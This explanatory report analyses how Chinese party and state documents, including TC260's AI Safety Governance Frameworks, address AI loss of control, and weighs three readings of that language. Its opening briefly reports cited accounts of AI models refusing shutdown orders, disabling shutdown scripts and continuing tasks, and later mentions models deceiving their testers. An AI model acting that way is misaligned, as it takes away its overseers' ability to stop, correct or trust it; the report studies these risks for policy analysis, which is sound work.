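# Loss of control and misalignment in Chinese official AI safety documents

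## Who writes China's AI safety documents and which ones bind

Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives an example in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which cites industry reports that some models refused orders to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script, and carried on with their task.

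Since 2024, the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state have addressed the risks of AI, including loss of control, in a growing number of official texts. These include a reform programme from the party's Central Committee, instructions from the Politburo, a speech by Xi Jinping and three versions of the Framework. Observers disagree about whether the language reflects a real priority. Any answer depends first on what kind of document each text is, because the duties AI companies must follow come from texts issued by lower-ranking bodies, not from those with the most political weight.

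### The party, the state and the regulators

China has a party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the party ranks above the state. The party's Central Committee has about 200 full members and usually meets about once a year. *China's Third Plenum*, a briefing from a New Zealand university's China centre, defines a plenum as a full meeting of this committee. According to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* (2024), the third plenum of each five-year term usually deals with economic reform, and the full text of its programme is published a few days after the first communiqué. Between plenums, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee run the party under Xi, the general secretary.

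On the state side, the National People's Congress (NPC) and its standing committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, governs day to day through its premier and ministries.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, belongs to both the party and state hierarchies. The party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission sits above it. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs that commission's general office and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 guide to the agencies behind the US–China talks on AI. The CAC's strongest tool is its filing system, the main clearance for generative AI services, which requires security assessments from developers of large foundation models.

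TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity), which issued all three versions of the Framework, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards agency, but works under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists Alibaba, Huawei, universities and government-linked institutes among the contributors to version 2.0. The official notice for version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names a data and technology centre of the CAC among the drafters, so the regulator helped write the document as well as guiding the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly revisions as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy, which would give it a reason to publish them regardless of what the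 drafters thought of the risks.

Two other bodies that recur are CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CNCERT issues security warnings and released Framework 2.0 jointly with TC260. MIIT handles industrial policy and technical standards, and CAICT, a research academy under it, tests AI models. The division of labour is loose. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision), spread through China. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, CNCERT issued one in March, and the Ministry of State Security followed a week later, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI. Also in March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory,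 and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation. The group brings together much of the expertise, but its job is to draft standards. According to Asia Society, China still has no single body with both the skill to evaluate the most advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

### Political authority and legal force

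No statute ranks Chinese documents by political weight, so the table below orders them by who adopts each kind, and neighbouring rows could arguably be swapped. The legal column is more certain because statutes determine most of it.

| Kind of document (highest political authority first) | Who issues it | Legal force for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | None by itself |
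| Readout (official summary of a closed meeting) | Politburo | None |
| Leader's speech | Xi, as party or state leader | None |
| Law | NPC or its standing committee | Binding; overrides everything below it |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; yields only to laws and the constitution |
| Departmental rule | CAC, MIIT and other departments | Binding, within limits that higher acts set |
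| Mandatory national standard | A ministry drafts, SAC approves the project and numbers it | Binding |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | None |
| Recommended national standard | SAC, through committees such as TC260 | Voluntary |

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 has great authority but little legal force. The official English version, CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), uses the word "resolution" in its full title, but most foreign specialists say "decision", which is closer to the Chinese. The day after the plenum, the party group inside the NPC's standing committee met to study the text and praised it as a "programmatic document", according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). Officials have until 2029 to complete the decision's reforms, and they answer to the party for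 doing so.

The Central Committee's decision binds companies only once a state body turns it into law or rules. NPC Observer counts seven laws that the decision expressly orders the legislature to pass or amend, on subjects from finance to cross-border corruption, and none is about AI. The clause on AI oversight is among the decision's other reforms. For most of these, NPC Observer expects the legislature either to write general provisions and leave the details to other bodies, or to play no part.

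Politburo readouts give regulators no new powers. They cover two kinds of meeting, study sessions and regular meetings. At a study session, an outside expert gives a lecture, followed by discussion and instructions from the general secretary. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, the official list for the current Politburo, records a session on AI on 25 April 2025, with Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University as lecturer. Being on the list is only a modest sign of attention, since the Politburo had held 25 sessions by April 2026, on topics that also included employment, border history and religious affairs. Regular meetings set policy. For example, People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026) reports that the 30 July 2026 meeting on the economy called for wider use of AI and better governance of it in the same sentence.

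The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws above the State Council's administrative regulations in legal force, and those regulations above departmental rules. The president signs the order that promulgates a law, the premier signs for a regulation, and the head of the department signs for a rule. Departments must also publish their rules in an official gazette. A contents page of the State Council's gazette on gov.cn lists one such rule, the CAC's Decree No. 14 on its own enforcement procedures. The CAC can make rules even though it answers to a party commission. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that the amended Legislation Law allows any body that a law designates to make rules, and that the state cryptography office, a party entity with only a nominal state identity, already had that power.

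Article 91 limits this power by barring departments from adding to the obligations of citizens or companies without grounds in a law or an act of the State Council. To make every developer prove that its models accept a shutdown command, for example, the CAC would need a basis in existing legislation or a new law. A Politburo readout or a speech, however forceful, would not be enough. Legal scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws that cover extreme risks, but in the spring of 2026 AI Safety in China still described it as unclear whether the state would pass one.

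Standards are a second route. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a guide from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, explains that mandatory national standards are in substance technical regulations, while all other standards are voluntary. Mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB and recommended ones GB/T. At the end of 2019, China had 2,111 mandatory national standards and 36,877 recommended ones. Voluntary standards can still bind a company, because it must disclose which standards it follows and its products must then meet them.

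The Framework has less legal force than any of these. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the US standards institute NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary guidance.

### How a phrase travels

Official wording in China usually moves down from the party's top documents, and the party publishes guides to spread it. After the Third Plenum, Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, which are under the party's propaganda and personnel departments, published *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问*, a question-and-answer guide to help readers understand the plenum's decision and carry it out. Ministries and committees then use the approved phrases in their own plans, and drafters of standards and rules take the phrases from those plans.

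TC260's Framework 3.0 repeats language from a speech Xi gave less than two months earlier. On 17 July 2026, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) put four questions about AI to an international audience in Shanghai and made four proposals. A digest from the state broadcaster, *天天学习丨中南海月刊（2026.07）* (2026), gives the Chinese wording of the second proposal as 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, or roughly "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability". The preface to Framework 3.0, released on 14 September, adopts this phrase as the guiding principle, refers to the four questions, and describes the technology in a string of phrases that matches the speech almost word for word.

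Eight weeks is fast and shows that TC260 was paying attention, but it is weak evidence of anything more. A committee under the CAC would very likely have repeated the leader's latest formula whatever its members believed about the risk, and the document containing the phrase is not binding. TC260's first Framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), also followed a political initiative. Its stated purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that Beijing had launched the year before.

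In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by that October. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding requirements much faster than the United States would. They also note that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far, so the speed of the labelling standards is weak evidence of how fast a standard on loss of control would move. As of spring 2026, TC260 had still not updated its plan for the standards to match version 2.0.

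The experts who lecture to the Politburo offer policy suggestions as well as explanations, so a phrase that looks like an order from the leadership may have started as a professor's advice. Asia Society also expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach top leaders quickly through Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

### *Anquan* and three other terms

The phrase that Xi and TC260 share includes *anquan* (安全), which is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". Chinese uses it for food safety and for national security, so an English translator has to choose, and the choice can change what the text seems to be about. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports Xi asking for AI that is "secure and controllable". On the cover of Framework 3.0, the same two characters are translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity"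 in the committee's name. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) reported that China would set up an "AI security supervision system", which to an English reader suggests spies and hackers more than faulty models. DataGuidance's *China* (2024) used "safety" in its headline about the first Framework, but called it the "Security Governance Framework" in the opening line.

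Translators can't always choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, because Chinese authors often mean both. The inherent *anquan* risks in TC260's latest list include models inventing facts, models deceiving their testers, and foreign governments cutting off China's chip supply. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* could mean any of these.

*Shikong* (loss of control) also has a broad meaning. Official documents use it for a system escaping human control altogether, an agent misbehaving, or a single robot failing in a group. Framework 2.0 also uses it for losing control of information, specifically the spread of weapons knowledge.

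Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can cause loss of control. A model that prioritizes finishing its task over following instructions is misaligned, but people lose control only if they can't stop it. They could also lose control of a well-aligned system through a software fault or an attack.

Frontier risk means severe risk from the most capable general models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts it into cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. CAICT's "frontier safety" tests, which it announced in February 2026, have a similar scope and include deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and a model's awareness of itself. Chinese authors also use "extreme" or "catastrophic" risks to mean much the same thing.

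### The main documents by date

- October 2018: Politburo study session on AI
- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative
- 18 July 2024: Third Plenum decision (published 21 July)
- 9 September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0
- 25 April 2025: Politburo study session on AI
- 15 September 2025: Framework 2.0, the date SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives
- 17 July 2026: Xi's speech in Shanghai
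- 30 July 2026: Politburo meeting on the economy
- 14 September 2026: Framework 3.0

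## Three readings of the language: priority, declaration, or a managed risk

None of the texts on that list obliges an AI company to do anything, so outsiders have to infer how much China's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Specialists have reached three conclusions. On the priority reading, the leaders fear loss of control and are making it a higher priority. On the declaration reading, the wording states a goal but creates no duty, budget, test or penalty, and its main use is diplomatic. On the managed-risk reading, officials believe in the danger but think standards and testing can contain it, and they rank it below development.

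Few of the people quoted below hold any of these views in a pure form, and several give arguments for two of them. The disagreement also matters outside China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument common among Americans who follow the subject: the United States should slow down, it can't unless China does, and China won't.

### A real and rising priority

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, is the best-known advocate of this view. Tse and a colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, discussed the subject in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose summary describes the Chinese government as well aware of AI's risks and working on them. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025) attacked the assumption that Beijing doesn't care about safety, arguing that it gives Washington cover for a reckless race. Concordia works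 with Chinese laboratories and hosts events at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so it knows the field well, but it also has a stake in others taking Chinese safety work seriously.

One argument for the priority reading is that the wording has moved up the hierarchy. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) traces the idea that AI must always remain under human control to ethical norms issued in September 2021 by an expert committee of the science ministry. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023, and nine months later the Third Plenum decision called for oversight of AI safety. In July 2026 Xi spoke of "loss of control" itself. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known use of the term for AI specifically, in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech. This upward movement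 is better evidence of priority than the usual pattern, in which lower bodies repeat wording from the top, although a Leninist party could also easily adopt the phrase "human control" for its own reasons.

Scientists with access to the leadership are the most likely to have brought concern about loss of control into official documents. *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (The Economist, 2024) described a split between "accelerationists", who stress AI's benefits, and "doomers", who think that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. The most prominent doomer was Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing award, computing's highest prize. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work on AI, and the next month Yao called AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. On the other side, Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who runs a state-backed programme to build human-level AI,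 compared the technology's importance to that of the Mao-era nuclear and satellite projects. The Economist judged the plenum decision, together with a study guide for party cadres, to be Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the doomers seriously.

Sheehan argues that such people might be heard because academics fill the government's advisory bodies in China, whereas technology executives dominate the debate in the United States. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly would end in catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, who gave the Politburo's April 2025 lecture, warned at that summer's World AI Conference that repeated self-improvement could lead to loss of control.

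The scientists' access to China's leaders doesn't show that the leaders agree with them, though. The readouts don't show whether either lecturer raised the subject with the Politburo or how its members responded. The scientists also disagree about timing. In July 2024, when Yao was calling for an urgent shift of research towards safety, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

The argument from self-interest is that a party that prizes control has its own reason to fear a technology that might escape it. Sheehan and Singer list among the party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, sees Xi's interest in maintaining order as an opening for talks on reducing risk. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* suggests that AI's unforeseen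 consequences may be more than the party-state can tolerate. This is probably the most robust of the arguments, because it doesn't rely on faith in scientists and would hold even if every diplomatic statement were insincere. But it establishes only a motive, which could also lead officials to focus on policing what chatbots tell citizens.

By 2026 more observers had moved towards this view. Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, saw the two countries starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects statements by Xi, two other members of the Politburo Standing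 Committee, diplomats and scientists as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. The memo's government quotations come almost entirely from diplomatic documents and speeches to international audiences, where sceptics would expect such statements.

### A declaration

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents widely different views from two well-connected observers, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo. Both are Asia Society fellows who attended the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and a sign that outsiders should take China's safety community seriously.

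Graylin concludes that Chinese regulators remain focused on information security and keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. In this account, loss of control is largely absent from the priorities of Chinese laboratories, which treat safety as compliance with government rules they already find burdensome. Graylin advises American negotiators to propose joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, because proposals built around loss of control are unlikely to win support.

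The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Triolo was looking mainly at Xi's speech and at research institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, while Graylin was looking at regulators and commercial developers. Graylin also grants that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions. He doesn't name his contacts, but they were well placed to know what regulators check, and less well placed to know what the Politburo fears.

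*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also supports the claim about regulation, finding that current measures mainly address harmful content and security. It recommends that Beijing require tests for catastrophic risk. In the first Framework, the possibility of AI competing with humans for control comes at the end of a long list of more familiar problems. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, treated it as a dramatic "final flourish" and called the document a roadmap, or even a wishlist.

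Sceptics also point to the priority China gives to growth. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party line that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The science minister, Yin Hejun, repeated a version of it in 2024 to urge faster progress in AI. According to The Economist, most of China's security officials at the time saw falling behind America as the bigger danger. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said Beijing was not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies.

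Diplomacy would then explain why officials use the language at all. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, but Sheehan points out that the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories and that Beijing also attended the summit because it feared being excluded from international rule-making. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China, Singer recounts, brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds a commercial motive in DigiChina's collection. As Chinese models catch up, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign customers and governments that they share international concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change of tone is "strategic or opportunistic".

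AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, represents a national commitment or is "mostly talk". When the article appeared, the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. A body meant to supervise Chinese developers would presumably have had a Chinese-language one. The article does not call the effort empty, however, because some of the association's members, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were already testing models for severe risks.

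### A managed risk

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave the fullest statement of the middle position in October 2025. They judged that China weighed the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks "in both rhetoric and practice". But they thought that by working through specific risks and countermeasures, Beijing might be giving substance to language that had been mostly symbolic. On their account, China hopes to avoid choosing between growth and safety. It wants technical standards and model evaluations, which experts can write with companies and revise often, to provide guardrails without burdensome new regulation.

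They considered the diplomatic explanation and mostly rejected it for Framework 2.0. The document had an official English translation and called for international cooperation, but the CAC released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. It could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. The earlier version had also led to Chinese standards, which suggested that its main readers were in China.

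Chinese officials and advisers have expressed similar views. AI Safety in China reported that Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. MIRI quotes another part of the speech as a sign of willingness to cooperate, but the brakes metaphor fits the managed-risk reading better, because the driver's aim is still to go fast. A later issue of AI Safety in China described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the possibility of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. This is hard to reconcile with claims that officials and their advisers have never considered the problem or that it is near the top of their agenda.

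Press reporting in September 2026, after a month of alarm in Silicon Valley, reached much the same conclusion. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), found that Chinese authorities considered the escape of advanced AI from human oversight "serious enough to plan for". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, summarising the New York Times, also described China as treating AI as manageable, with benefits that outweigh its risks.

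Confidence that the state can cope may come partly from its power over companies. Lily Kuo opens The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) by imagining that Beijing would respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. None of these measures would reach a model that had copied itself to servers abroad, so this confidence could be sincere but misplaced.

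The ranking of safety below growth may also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles since 2017 as China's view of its technological position and economy has changed. On loss of control, Lu argues that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and that their language became more forward-leaning as the models neared the frontier. Thorbecke reports Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, saying that Chinese developers may need to go faster before they too can "feel the risks". By December 2026 Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor issue.

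Much of the detailed case for managed risk comes from two researchers who often write together, so their articles should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The managed-risk reading also needs predictions that could turn out wrong, because it can account for both strong words, as evidence that officials take the danger seriously, and weak rules, as evidence that growth comes first.

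### Why the words fit all three

A statement helps to separate two explanations only if one makes it much more likely than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leadership that fears losing control of AI would put "AI must always be under human control" into a major speech 95 times out of 100, and that a leadership interested only in diplomacy would do so 80 times. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the phrase, put the chance that the fear is real at about 54%. An act that requires a sacrifice can change the estimate much more. If the fearful leadership would delay a valuable model 30 times out of 100 and the one interested only in diplomacy would do so 3 times, seeing a delay should raise the same observer's estimate from 50% to about 91%.

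The vocabulary makes the documents harder to interpret. Sheehan notes that senior leaders had promised for years that AI would be safe or secure, reliable and controllable, in contexts that suggested national security and sovereign control over the technology. Arcesati lists several meanings of "control" in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic suppliers. She finds it unclear from Xi's July speech whether China's leaders worry about misalignment as international safety researchers define it.

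Observers even draw opposite conclusions from the Framework's publication in English. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be aimed mainly at a domestic audience despite its English translation, while Thorbecke saw version 3.0, which also appeared in English, as clearly aimed at Western readers. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI as "fearmongering" while Xi told Washington that AI must stay under human control. A government that is frightened of AI but distrusts American motives could make both statements, and so could one that isn't frightened.

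Detail is somewhat better evidence of serious concern than slogans are. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, advises American officials not to take their Chinese counterparts' word that they treat a risk "very seriously", but thinks sustained discussion tends to reveal whether the other side has put thought and work into it. Published documents allow a weaker version of this test, because a warning is easier to copy than a workable shutdown procedure.

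### What each reading predicts

The three views do differ on what should accompany the words. The table gives the prediction that follows most naturally from each.

| Point | Priority | Declaration | Managed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of wording | Named dangerous abilities, with thresholds that trigger action | Broad goals, or vivid scenarios without matching measures | Technical measures for loss of control, as one item in a long list |
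| Whose control | People's ability to stop an AI system, whoever runs it | The state's control over information, companies and foreign technology | Both, with little effort to separate them |
| Binding duties | Enforceable duties on loss of control for the most capable models | Binding rules on content, none on loss of control | Voluntary standards first, then narrow rules for products in wide use |
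| Testing | Required tests before release, by a body that can block it | Required tests for banned content; other safety work mainly for show | Growing skill at testing for severe risks, with little power to act on the results |
| Conduct when safety has a cost | Delays or lost sales, accepted before any disaster | Safety gives way each time | Cheap precautions now, costly ones only once the danger looks near |

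Specificity is the weakest of the five, for the reasons above, but it has some value. A government that intended to act would need to tell companies which abilities are dangerous and what to do when a model acquires them. Diplomatic texts don't need this detail, and including it may even reduce support for them.

Even if officials mean the party's control when they warn of losing control, that would not be enough to support the declaration reading. On the argument from self-interest, the party fears runaway AI because it would threaten the party. Concern for political control therefore counts against the priority reading only if officials also neglect the case in which a system escapes its own developer. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the security minister's essay of September 2026 names the security of the political regime among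 AI's six main risks, but this does not settle the matter by itself.

Some observers named their indicators for duties and testing in advance, which makes the indicators harder to adjust afterwards. In August 2024, Sheehan proposed watching whether China created or strengthened institutions for frontier safety and whether regulators began to require developers to test for frontier risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a similar check for the Shanghai conference that July, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. AI Frontiers suggested checking whether developers keep the voluntary promises they have signed. After Xi's speech in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's collection that regulators would step up capability testing before release and tighten the rules on what companies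 may release. New tests would seriously weaken the declaration reading if they covered loss of control, but not if they covered only content and cyberattacks.

Which precautions officials take, and at what cost, should distinguish the readings best and could also show that the managed-risk reading is wrong. An expensive precaution taken well before any accident, such as holding back a leading model that foreign customers want, would suggest that officials rank safety higher than Sheehan and Singer supposed. If they persistently neglected cheap measures, they would seem to rank it lower. Publishing safety test results, for example, costs a company little, yet only five of China's ten leading model developers reported any alongside a release in the year before Concordia's 2026 report, cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). This is evidence against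 the companies first, and against the government to the extent that it could have required publication and didn't.

### Late rules and missing rules

Binding duties could be absent for several reasons besides indifference, even though they seem to offer the clearest test of the three readings. Chinese regulators often work by what the China Media Project translates as "small incisions", issuing standards and guidelines on narrow subjects, whereas the European Union passed a single AI act. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, describes a consistent policy since 2023 of favouring both governance and development, in which the State Council has told regulators to act narrowly and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. Under such a policy, a risk that has not yet caused harm would normally appear in guidance long before it appeared in law.

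Disagreement can also delay a law. China had planned a national AI law for 2024, but The Economist reported that it dropped off the government's agenda because the ministries could not agree. The industry ministry was drawing attention to safety, while the science ministry and economic planners wanted speed. In August 2026, an official at a United Nations meeting said China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. There is also a technical obstacle, because regulators can't sensibly require companies to pass a test for loss of control until a reliable one exists. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring such risks as immature everywhere.

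The existence of a binding rule also proves less than it might appear to. In November 2022 the CAC required digital watermarks on AI-generated video, but the rule had little effect. Nearly two years later companies were not observing it uniformly, some were removing watermarks for paying subscribers, and the authorities seemed to be tolerating this. TC260 then conceded in the first Framework that earlier regulation had been inadequate. The Framework was voluntary, but it helped to produce a stronger rule, the labelling standards of 2025.

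Lateness only partly explains the lack of an enforceable duty. The CAC's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and required filing for services able to influence public opinion. Chinese regulators can therefore move fast on a new technology when political content is at stake. TC260 first described AI competing with humans for control in September 2024, and each further year without an enforceable duty on that risk makes it more plausible that the cause is low priority rather than slow procedure.

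## What the party leadership has said, from 2018 to 2026

China's top leaders have promised since 2018 that AI will remain controllable, but Xi did not speak publicly of losing control of it until July 2026. Over those eight years, the leaders' descriptions of the danger became more urgent and their instructions somewhat more concrete. The leaders do not explain in any of the texts quoted below how an AI system might escape its operators.

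Most of what outsiders know comes from readouts, which condense a long speech into about a page. Xinhua, the state news agency, usually publishes them within a day or so of a meeting. A January 2026 readout omitted Xi's words about technology getting out of control, and the public saw them only when a party journal printed the full speech about four months later. The absence of a phrase from a readout is therefore poor evidence that nobody used it.

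### From "potential risks" to general AI

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, according to the translator's notes to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi told officials to assess and guard against the "potential risks" (潜在风险) of AI and to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Leaders have repeated the three adjectives ever since. DigiChina translated the first, *anquan*, as "secure" in 2018.

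Nothing in the 2018 wording suggests a system that resists its operators. ChatGPT was four years away, and most commercial AI then recognised images or ranked content. "Controllable" probably meant that the technology was reliable, served the state's purposes and didn't leave China dependent on foreign suppliers.

On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of "general AI" (通用人工智能) at a regular meeting on the economy. It also called for an environment that encourages innovation and for attention to "guarding against risks" (重视防范风险). The Chinese term for general AI can mean either artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most tasks, or AI with many uses. The Politburo mentioned risks last and gave no examples. Kristy Loke, writing for DigiChina, interprets the meeting as a call to balance development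 with governance. The meeting's readout covers AI in a single sentence, so it can hardly support a much stronger interpretation.

Six months later, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi proposed that AI should be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The Initiative was a diplomatic text, and the first instruction on AI safety in a major domestic reform programme came in July 2024.

### Two clauses in the Third Plenum decision

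The Third Plenum decision contains 60 numbered items in 15 parts. Its clause on AI safety, 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish a system for supervising AI safety"), is twelve characters long. It is in item 51, on public safety, in the part on national security. Earlier sentences in the same item cover disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity. The AI clause is in the same sentence as a promise to strengthen cybersecurity.

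Officials can learn more from the clause's location than from its wording. The Central Committee placed AI alongside factory explosions, contaminated food and epidemics, which are hazards the state tries to prevent through inspections, early warnings and assigned responsibility. It could have put the clause in the part on science or on economic development, where safety would have looked more like a condition attached to growth. AI Safety in China concludes that the decision "prominently linked AI safety with national security". But the item containing the clause could cover a model that fails, a criminal who misuses one and a foreign hacker who attacks one, and the clause doesn't specify which of these the new system should supervise.

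The Central Committee used the verb 建立, which means to set up something new, so it was in effect acknowledging that China did not yet have such a system. For generative AI it used 完善, "improve", because the CAC's interim rules had been in force for almost a year.

The generative AI clause, 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 ("improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI"), is in a different part of the decision, on culture, in an item on internet governance. The neighbouring sentences deal with unified management of news propaganda and online opinion, and with protecting minors online. The decision also lists AI, along with aerospace and quantum technology, among the strategic industries for which the party promised better policies.

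This division matters because the models most likely to create frontier risks are generative models, and the Central Committee treated those as an online content issue. The safety clause does not specify a type of AI. The arrangement fits Graylin's account of regulators who think first about information, but it is not strong evidence for that account, because such reform programmes often divide one technology among several bureaucracies.

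A December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the national security authorities, interpreted the clause broadly. The essay, which AI Safety in China summarises, predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for the next five years because the decision had included it. The risks it listed included deepfakes, unexplainable models, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the possibility that China would develop AI more slowly than other countries. It accepted that scientific innovation could cause a catastrophe and rejected developing first and governing later, but it did not discuss people losing control of AI.

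### The study guide

The strongest language connected with the plenum comes from a study guide for party cadres, which went further than any earlier published leadership text on AI. According to The Economist, the guide urged China to abandon growth that sacrifices safety and to regulate before harm occurs. It also argued that AI must always be controllable because AI will determine the fate of humanity.

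The passage's weight depends partly on who wrote it, and The Economist names no author. It reports talk that Xi edited the guide personally. If he did, the passage would be much closer to his own view than an ordinary commentary, but a secondhand remark about editing does not show that he chose these sentences or gave them particular thought.

The Central Committee adopted the decision but not the guide. An official who ignored the guide would break no law, and regulators could not punish a company under it. But cadres study these books and borrow from them when they write local plans, so a guide can still have practical influence.

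The line about growth also resembles an older slogan. After a series of industrial accidents in 2013, Xi said that development must never sacrifice human lives, and officials have repeated versions of this in campaigns on mines, factories and building sites. The guide's drafters may have extended the slogan to AI because the plenum had placed AI alongside workplace safety. That would make the line less original than it looks in translation, but the drafters would still have chosen to treat AI as a technology that can kill people.

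### Davos and a place among public hazards

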